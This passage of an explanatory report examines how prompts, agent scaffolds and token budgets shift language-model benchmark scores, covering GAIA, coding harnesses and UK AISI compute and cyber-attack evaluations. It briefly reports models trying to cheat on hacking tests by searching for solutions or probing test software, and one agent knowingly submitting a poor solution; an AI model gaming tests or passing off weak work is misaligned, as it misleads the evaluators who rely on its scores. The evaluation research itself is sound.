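Solved examples can even lower scores by interrupting this habit. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions, with answers but no working, before the real question. The share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy was 5.7 points lower than without examples. When the researchers forced short answers in both conditions, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The examples helped a little, but they also led the models to skip the working. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three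 answer-only examples similarly lowered scores in maths and science but helped most models with question answering and summaries.

Examples that include the steps can also lower scores. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. Mathstral, a model specialised in maths, scored 83.8% with the bare question and at most 74.2% with worked examples from the benchmark's training set. It scored up to 85.5% when the examples were its own correct solutions, so the style of the human-written examples probably caused the drop. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B did better with some guidance, scoring 67.3% with the bare question, up to 80.3% with worked examples and 81.4% with "Let's think step by step".

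Better examples do little to change this. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) used solutions written by stronger models as examples. These usually beat the standard examples but gave little or no gain over using no examples.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) disagrees, at least for smaller reasoning models. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, one worked example raised the scores of several versions of DeepSeek's R1 by 303% to 467% over a direct prompt. These are relative gains, and a score can only grow by 467% if it starts below 18%. Such a low starting score may mean the direct prompt kept the models from reasoning as they normally would, in which case the example mainly restored their normal reasoning. Using more than one example rarely helped and often lowered scores. DeepSeek advised against using examples with the full R1.

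So this source of variation is shrinking, but mainly for prompts that leave a model free to reason. Ariel and colleagues report that three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. Adding the sentence that raised one GPT-3 score more than fourfold would do little to improve those models' scores.

Whether a model writes out its working without being asked is a propensity, and in these experiments it drives the capability score. Ariel and colleagues reworded the sentence that asked for the final answer and counted how often each model gave a long reply. In every model whose share of long replies changed noticeably (13 on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500, both maths benchmarks), accuracy rose with that share. When the models were forced to give short answers, the same rewordings left accuracy flat.

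## Agent scaffolds: large effects on GAIA, small ones on coding tasks

A prompt changes what a model reads before it starts work, while a scaffold also affects what happens afterwards, including whether anything checks the answer. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants, changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 percentage points. Comparisons of coding tools have mostly found differences of less than 10 points, often no larger than the difference between two runs of the same tool. However, much of the GAIA result depends on a weak baseline scaffold, and weak or unfamiliar scaffolds can lower coding scores by just as much.

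### Three scaffolds and one question

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on the two easier of GAIA's three levels, with 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 at Level 2. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (from the least to the most capable of Anthropic's range), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted every question three times in every scaffold, for a total of 6,255 attempts, of which 5,907 ran to completion. Starace registered the predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data.

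One Level 1 question is about the website of Cornell Law School's Legal Information Institute. The model has to find the fifth set of federal rules in alphabetical order, then the article with "witnesses" in the most titles, and then the word that the latest amendment removed from that article's first rule. The fifth set is the Federal Rules of Evidence. It has an article called "Witnesses", but the word appears in more titles in the article on opinions and expert testimony, so a model that doesn't count will probably choose the wrong article.

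ReAct, the baseline scaffold, is a loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. On this question, the model might open the website, find the Rules of Evidence, open an article and read the notes on its first rule. The loop ends when the model gives an answer, and no separate step checks whether it chose the right article.

In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plays three roles in turn. As planner, it has no tools and writes a short list of steps, such as counting the titles in each article. As actor, it uses the tools to carry out the steps and submits an answer. As rater, it compares the answer with the question and accepts it or gives a reason for rejecting it. If the actor had gone straight to "Witnesses" without counting the titles, the rater might reject the answer for that reason, and the planner would then revise the list.

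Planner-then-Executor also begins with a written plan, which repeats the required answer format. The model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and follows it using the tools. There is no rater, so a plan that names the wrong article can lead to a wrong answer unless the model corrects the mistake along the way.

### Gaps by model and level

The table shows accuracy at Level 2 as a percentage, and the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold in percentage points. It excludes attempts that a software fault cut short.

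| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The gap for Opus at Level 2 is far too large to be chance, with a 95% interval of 21 to 36 points. The small gaps are less certain because each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, which random variation alone would make positive. For GPT-5.5, no two scaffolds differed significantly at either level, and its gap of about 6 points may be mostly noise.

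Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. Within the Claude family, this was true at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all. The data can't distinguish between two possible explanations. A poor scaffold may leave more ability unused when a strong model faces a hard task. Or the gap at Level 1 may be small because Opus had little room to improve, since it scored between 81% and 84% there with every scaffold.

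A model's strength did not predict its gap across companies either. The best Level 2 scores of Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 were all between 82% and 86%, but their gaps were 28, 17 and 6 points. GPT-5.5 scored about 21 points higher than Opus with ReAct, but the two were almost equal when each model was judged by its best score across the three scaffolds.

### What lies behind the 28 points

The software fault affected only the Claude models. Partway through the tests, Anthropic's servers began to return an error code for web pages that the standard software library could not read. This ended 314 attempts, all of them in the two planning scaffolds. Starace analysed the results both with these attempts counted as wrong and without them, and for Claude the choice matters a great deal. The gaps, in points, were:

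| Model | Level 1, counted as wrong | Level 1, left out | Level 2, counted as wrong | Level 2, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |

Counting the faulty attempts as wrong lowers the planning scaffolds' scores for a reason unrelated to the model or to planning. For Opus, this halves their lead over ReAct at Level 2 and creates a gap in ReAct's favor at Level 1, where ReAct then seems to be the best scaffold.

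Excluding the attempts ended by the fault may overcorrect. The fault tended to occur when a model fetched a page late in a long search, so the affected questions were probably harder than average. At Level 2, the fault ended 43 of Opus's attempts in Planner-Actor-Rater. If Opus would otherwise have solved half of these, the gap would have been about 22 points.

Starace also ran a third analysis, limited to questions on which every model finished at least one attempt in every scaffold. Opus's gap was again 14 points, but this is not an independent check because the analysis still counts faulty attempts on those questions as wrong. The remaining 34 incomplete attempts did not finish because prompts grew too long, PDF files were too large, or a content filter repeatedly stopped Sonnet on the Cornell question.

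The scaffolds also had different tools, which is a more serious problem for the interpretation. ReAct, used unmodified from a public testing package, had a web browser but no search tool or text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, including search and an editor. Between those two, accuracy at Level 2 differed by 1.3 points for Opus, 3.5 for Sonnet and 4.3 for GPT-5.5, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Only Gemini and Haiku clearly did better in one than in the other, by 11 and 26 points.

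Almost all of Opus's 28-point difference is therefore between ReAct and the other two scaffolds, and the lack of a search tool may explain much of it. Tools are part of a scaffold, so the result still shows that a capability score depends on the scaffold, but it is weak evidence that planning or rating makes Opus better at research.

Haiku's result is better evidence about the structure of the loop. Haiku made about 4 tool calls per Level 2 attempt in Planner-then-Executor, compared with 30 in ReAct, and got fewer answers right. It may often have answered before finding enough evidence, with no rater to send it back.

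Starace planned to test all the models with their reasoning modes on, but ran them with reasoning off after a pilot showed that its cost rose unpredictably. This probably widened the gaps between scaffolds, because a scaffold that requires a written plan makes the model do some of the thinking that a reasoning mode would have provided anyway. Similarly, HELM's plain prompt put Claude, but not the reasoning model o3 Mini, at a disadvantage on medical calculations.

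Earlier GAIA results give some support for this. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% in a general-purpose scaffold and 57.6% in Open Deep Research, which Hugging Face built for web research. With a high reasoning setting, the same model scored 64.8% in the general-purpose scaffold, which more than made up the difference. o4-mini, which always reasons, scored 54.5% and 55.8% in the two scaffolds. DeepSeek V3 does not reason by default, but it did better in the general-purpose scaffold, scoring 36.4% against 28.5%. A lack of reasoning can therefore make a model more dependent on its scaffold, but it doesn't determine which scaffold works better.

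### Coding tools compared with the model held fixed

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR mostly uses two of its own scaffolds, Triframe and a version of ReAct. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose each action and others choose the best proposal. Sceptics had suspected that these general scaffolds gave low results, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools for their own models.

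In February 2026, METR compared the scaffolds Claude Code and ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex and Triframe using GPT-5. It estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data at random many times and recalculating the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

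These shares indicate which scaffold was probably better but not by how much, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. METR ruled out some simple explanations for the lack of an advantage. It corrected scores where the marking program had rejected right answers because of spaces or line breaks, and it found that quadrupling the token budget barely changed the result for Claude Code. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may suit Codex better.

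Another reason, suggested by the transcripts, may be that Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, compared three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. These differences of 0 to 8 points could be due to chance, except perhaps the largest. (The paper's count of failures implies slightly lower scores and a largest difference of 10 points.) The study may understate the effect of a harness, because Vats and Golev gave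 all three nearly the same system prompt.

Token use differed far more between scaffolds than success rates did. With Qwen, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose's 28,000. The real difference is probably smaller, because Goose's count probably omits much of the text that is resent to the model. Coding agents normally resend the whole conversation at every step, but at Goose's success rate, 28,000 tokens per solved task works out to about 750 tokens per step, which is implausibly low. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap.

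The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. Goose tended to stop when stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of steps, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two scaffolds with the same success rate can therefore leave a user with quite different problems.

None of these comparisons shows how much a score would have changed if the testers had run the same scaffold again. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. The model has to repair the code so that the project's tests pass.

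On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points.

With only 45 tasks, however, the comparison would miss even a real difference of 13 points about half the time. Liu and Han therefore ran four of the models on 445 other tasks from the benchmark. Of the 12 differences between pairs of harnesses, 8 were reliably within 5 points. A single run can also mislead. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a difference that would have counted as significant on its own.

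Costs varied less across harnesses than in Vats and Golev's study, but the size of the variation still depended on the model. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not solve detectably more tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5, the cost difference was 8%.

Years of work on one harness might still change scores more than switching between finished harnesses does. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, looked for such gains across 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding tool for Alibaba's Qwen models. They ran every release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, always with the model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B.

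Across releases, the share of solved tasks averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time. One of the best results came from one of the earliest releases. Tokens per task grew from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Liu and Han similarly found, on a smaller scale, that with Claude Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code solved about as many of the 45 hard tasks as the current release did.

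Chance explains much of the variation between releases, though probably not all of it. Two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of the tasks. With that much randomness, we would expect 35 equally good releases to spread over roughly 10 points, but the observed range was 16. The share of tasks on which the agent made any code change varied more, from 52% to 94%. So some updates probably affected how readily the model submitted an attempt, which is closer to a propensity than a capability.

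### Why the results differ

Scaffolds have sometimes had larger effects on coding scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. It solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public scaffold known to use the same model had reached 62.2%, a difference as large as the one Starace found for Opus.

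According to Pimpale and colleagues, the better scaffolds have two advantages: they often use more computation on each task, for example by making several attempts and choosing one, and they build in knowledge of the benchmark, with separate prompts for locating the bug, writing tests and trying again. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the researchers forecast a smaller difference between simple and highly tuned scaffolds, probably because fewer people had tried to raise scores on it.

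By late 2026, a minimal scaffold was less of a handicap on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 391 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 completed in all three harnesses, it solved 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 95.1% in Claude Code. Scores this high leave little room for a gap, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored about 70%, also did at least as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code. Newer models probably test their repairs and try again without a scaffold that tells them to, just as they now write out their reasoning without being asked. The 2026 comparisons also used finished products, whereas Pimpale and colleagues compared a deliberately simple scaffold with the best published one.

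A scaffold that connects badly to the benchmark can lower scores even more than a simple one. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same model and harness solved 19.1% of coding tasks with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Ben Sghaier and colleagues excluded a release of Qwen Code in which a bug had made most of the tools unavailable. Including it might have made the range across releases much wider. The measured effect of scaffolds therefore depends heavily on the worst scaffold in a study. In Starace's study, the worst scaffold for most models at Level 2 was the one without a search tool.

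The type of task matters too. GAIA questions often require information from the web, and a browser may be a poor substitute for a search engine. In a software project, the model can do nearly everything from the command line, including reading, searching and editing files, so extra tools add less. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, the number of hard problems Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. Hacking may be more like GAIA, since the security company XBOW reported much better results from GPT-5 in its own agent than the release tests had suggested.

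Web access would also have changed the coding comparison, because the scores would have partly measured whether a model looked up the answer, in addition to its programming ability. In early runs with an internet connection, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the official repair from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection.

The effect of a scaffold depends on the model as well as the type of task. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 29 points and Opus 5.5's by about 2. On GAIA, the three scaffolds made little difference to GPT-5.5's score.

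### When a scaffold suits one model and not another

Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Starace tested for it by comparing a statistical model in which each scaffold helps every AI model equally with one in which the benefit can vary by AI model. The second fit the data much better, however the analysis treated the faulty attempts. For example, Planner-then-Executor was the best scaffold for Gemini and the worst for Haiku.

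On coding tasks, too, a scaffold's effect depends on the model. In METR's preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. In *SWE-EVO* (2025), a benchmark of larger software changes, most models scored about the same in the OpenHands and SWE-agent harnesses, but the GLM models did much better in SWE-agent. Averaging over models can hide such effects, because one model's gain cancels another's loss.

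Liu and Han traced one difference between harnesses to how OpenCode handles long replies. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on the 445 tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses. Its replies sometimes hit the length limit, and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. This ended 34 attempts, all but one of which failed. Claude Code cut off replies in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue. When the limit in OpenCode was raised, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but is not statistically significant. A model that writes shorter replies would not have had this problem.

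Training in one scaffold can create such dependence. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open models on SWE-bench Verified before and after other developers had fine-tuned them on recordings of successful coding work, much of it in OpenHands. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved for two models that had trained on OpenHands recordings and the models they started from:

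| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| After SWE-Lego training | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| After Nebius training | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the difference between the best and worst scaffold, from 21 to 44 points for the first model and from 14 to 29 for the second. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the models had learned patterns specific to the scaffold they were trained in, especially its way of planning. The OpenHands scores after training come from earlier reports rather than the researchers' own runs, so the drop on other scaffolds may be exaggerated.

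Much of the improvement carried over to other scaffolds. Training raised the score in seven of the eight combinations, by 6 to 30 points, and the largest gain was in mini-SWE-agent, which is very unlike OpenHands. The one loss occurred because the SWE-Lego model wrote its tool commands in a format that OpenCode could not read, so most of its attempts contained no usable action. Its score of 8.4% is therefore a poor measure of its programming ability, just as Phi-4's 0.7% under the JSON prompt was a poor measure of its knowledge.

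Thangarajah and colleagues also collected 576 successful Claude Code runs in which the model wrote a plan and then followed it. Fine-tuning a model on these runs improved its performance in other scaffolds too.

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on the model of that name, DeepSeek warns that a model fitted too closely to one harness may do much worse in another. DeepSeek tested its own model in several scaffolds and concluded that it transfers well. Liu and Han's results for the same model mostly agree. Over two runs of the 445 tasks, the harnesses differed by less than 2 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, however, the model solved 27 in each run with OpenCode but only 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. This 14-point difference (90% interval 7 to 23) was the largest of many that Liu and Han measured, so luck probably inflated it, but it suggests that good transfer on a whole benchmark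 may not extend to its hardest tasks.

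## Token budgets: the UK AI Security Institute's measurements

A model in a good scaffold can still fail a task because the tester stops it too early. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured this effect by giving models much larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The larger budgets added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, which consists of very hard maths problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which consists of expert questions from many subjects. They added almost nothing on HealthBench, which tests medical advice, or on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repairs. On hacking tasks, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens.

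### Bigger budgets, summaries and repeated answers

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without, using the same ReAct-style scaffold. For two hacking benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI results, which covered ten models on one and five on the other. Some of these models were also in the main experiment.

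The budget, which included the model's reasoning, was 5 to 30 million tokens per run in the main experiment and 50 or 100 million on the hacking benchmarks. Most of the tokens in an agent's run come from resending the conversation. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), 99% of the tokens counted over 693 agent runs were input. The system reused earlier computation for most of that input and processed only 6% of the total afresh. This helps explain why AISI's hacking runs cost only about $10 each on average with a 50-million-token limit.

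A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and for some of these models the limit was 200,000 tokens. Whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model so that work could continue.

The model could also submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, it received a prompt to refine the answer or try a different approach. In runs without feedback, the scaffold reported only that it had saved the answer. In runs with feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. To limit repetition, a second language model compared the latest answers and ended the run if three or more in a row meant the same thing.

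### How to read a cumulative success curve

McFadyen and colleagues report their results as cumulative success curves, which show the share of runs that have succeeded by the time each has used a given number of tokens. Let s_i be the credit for run i, which is 1 if any of its answers was correct and 0 otherwise. (On HealthBench, it is the best score among the run's answers.) Let κ_i be the number of tokens the run had used when it first earned that credit. Over N runs, the height of the curve at t tokens is

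$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where the last factor is 1 if the run had earned its credit by t tokens and 0 if it had not.

Suppose a model makes four runs. One succeeds after 200,000 tokens, one after 3 million and one after 8 million, and the fourth never succeeds. The curve shows a success rate of 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. A tester who capped runs at 1 million tokens would have reported 25%. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model could reach with more tokens.

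Estimating a low-budget score from a longer run assumes that the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. This may not hold for a model that is told its limit. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, one model succeeded in only 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks with a budget of 115,000 output tokens, because it used up the budget before writing anything. When the researchers added a notice about the remaining budget, the agent used the notice to stop in time.

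The curve also cannot fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The method can therefore show that extra tokens help, but not that they hurt. It is a version of the maximum convention, applied within each run.

In its July 2026 summary *More compute, more capability*, AISI argues that a model's capability is the whole curve of scores across token budgets, not any single score. This makes capability stable across budgets by definition, because a larger budget reveals more of the curve without changing it. The score a tester reports still depends on the budget. Sharkey and colleagues' absolute capabilities are likewise stable across tools by definition.

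### Where more tokens helped

The table compares the largest budget in common use with the one McFadyen and colleagues allowed. Gains are in points, averaged over the six models. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing the overall gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Gain, all runs | Gain without feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
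|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. The researchers used only 12 problems, so the average gain is between one and two more problems solved. The gain also varied widely between models. The problems come from the public part of the benchmark, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

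Scores barely rose on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, but its token budget grew by little more than a third. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, almost as much as on FrontierMath. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, nearly doubling an already large budget made hardly any difference.

The usual budgets for software tasks also vary widely. Public tests of SWE-Bench Pro limit the model to between 50 and 250 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. The table starts from the high end of that range. AISI starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million. A tester would therefore miss a lot with a 50-step limit but very little with a 250-step limit. METR found that quadrupling the budget barely changed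 Claude Code's results, perhaps because the original budget was already large enough.

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack, and a model has no such check on its medical advice. This explanation fits HLE less well, because the models had no tools there either and still gained 12 points. With no tools and at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply, a model on HLE probably spent most of its larger budget submitting further answers.

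### Does crediting any correct answer inflate the score?

One objection to these scores, especially on HLE, is that they are probably higher because the model could submit repeatedly and learn each time that its last answer was wrong. Repeated submissions raised HLE scores by 25.2 points over the first answer with feedback, compared with 9.3 points without it. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

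A larger budget helped less when the model had no feedback, especially on HLE, where the gain was 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it. On FrontierMath, the gain was 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it.

Removing feedback answers only part of the objection, because a run still gets credit if any of its answers was correct. On HLE, repeated submissions added 9.3 points in total, so they could account for all of the 8.3-point gain from the larger budget. On FrontierMath, they added only 5.3 points without feedback, less than half of what the larger budget added. At least 6 points must therefore have come from runs in which the first answer was correct but arrived after more than a million tokens.

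McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or only the last answer. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers report no fall, because models that found a correct repair kept it. (This can only be true of the last answer, since counting the first would lose the 12.7 points from repeated submissions.)

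The Institute also reports that its findings about larger budgets were the same under all three scoring rules. This supports the general pattern, but probably not the size of every gain. If only the first answer to an HLE question counts, the rest of a 5-million-token budget can do little to improve the score.

Whether feedback is realistic depends on the use. A programmer can run tests and a mathematician can have a computer check a proof, so a model in those settings could learn that its answer was wrong. Someone asking for medical advice usually can't tell the model whether its answer was wrong. When nobody can check the answers, the last one is probably the fairest to count, although a small pilot suggested that a language model could often pick out the best one afterwards.

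More answers also give the judge more chances to accept a wrong one, but this hardly matters on HLE. The researchers had two stronger models re-mark a sample, and the original judge, GPT-4o-mini, had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. It had also rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so if anything it was too strict.

HealthBench marks were much noisier, with errors in both directions about equally common. McFadyen and colleagues score each run by its best mark, and the best of several noisy marks will tend to be too high. Some of the 14 points that repeated submissions added on HealthBench may therefore come from marking errors. The paper concludes that these errors cancel out on average, which would be true of an average mark but not of the best one.

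### What newer models gain from a larger budget

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older ones could not, or because it solves the same tasks more often. McFadyen and colleagues separate these with three measures:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach.
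- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded one of the hacking tests because it has only one task. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the shorter hacking tasks and 25 on TerminalBench, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

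Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath and HLE. It improved most on the hacking tasks. Among those that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

A tester can also divide the same budget among several shorter runs and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. On HLE, dividing the budget equally among ten runs raised the average score to 60.6%, from 41.7% for one long run. On FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, dividing the budget added only 3 to 6 points, and a single run needed millions of tokens before it was worth starting another.

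Newer models gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run, which suggests that they can work productively for long stretches without starting over. On open-ended problems, however, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found strong early gains in solution quality that then faded. Eventually, continuing a run gave worse results than spending the same tokens on independent attempts.

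### Hacking tasks and The Last Ones

AISI had first noticed the effect of larger budgets in its hacking tests. Most of these are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to obtain a hidden string of characters, the flag. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

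Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets. In the later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, by at least 1 point per tenfold increase. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a paper by researchers outside AISI, reports that success on the Cybench hacking exercises also rose with token use. On a benchmark for defenders, by contrast, the top-scoring model used about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models, but this compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a larger budget would have helped any one of them.

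The models in AISI's hacking tests always learned when they had succeeded, and there are no runs without this feedback for comparison. Inflated scores are less of a worry here than on HLE because a model is unlikely to guess a flag. A real attacker would also usually know whether an attack had worked.

Cheating is a greater concern, because a longer run gives a model more opportunities to cheat. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried at least once to cheat on hacking tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. AISI says its staff read the records of its published tests and that, as far as they know, no successful cheating has raised the scores. However, the staff could have missed some cheating.

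The Last Ones is the clearest example of a task that needs a large token budget. It simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although it estimated 14 in its first paper on the test. The network has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

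That paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reported that with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the same evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. In later tests, a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

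No model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who set the limit at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could carry out the attack.

A large budget did not make up for a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before it reached its token limit. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, even though it could also use up to 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

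AISI has since built harder simulations. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, succeeded in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

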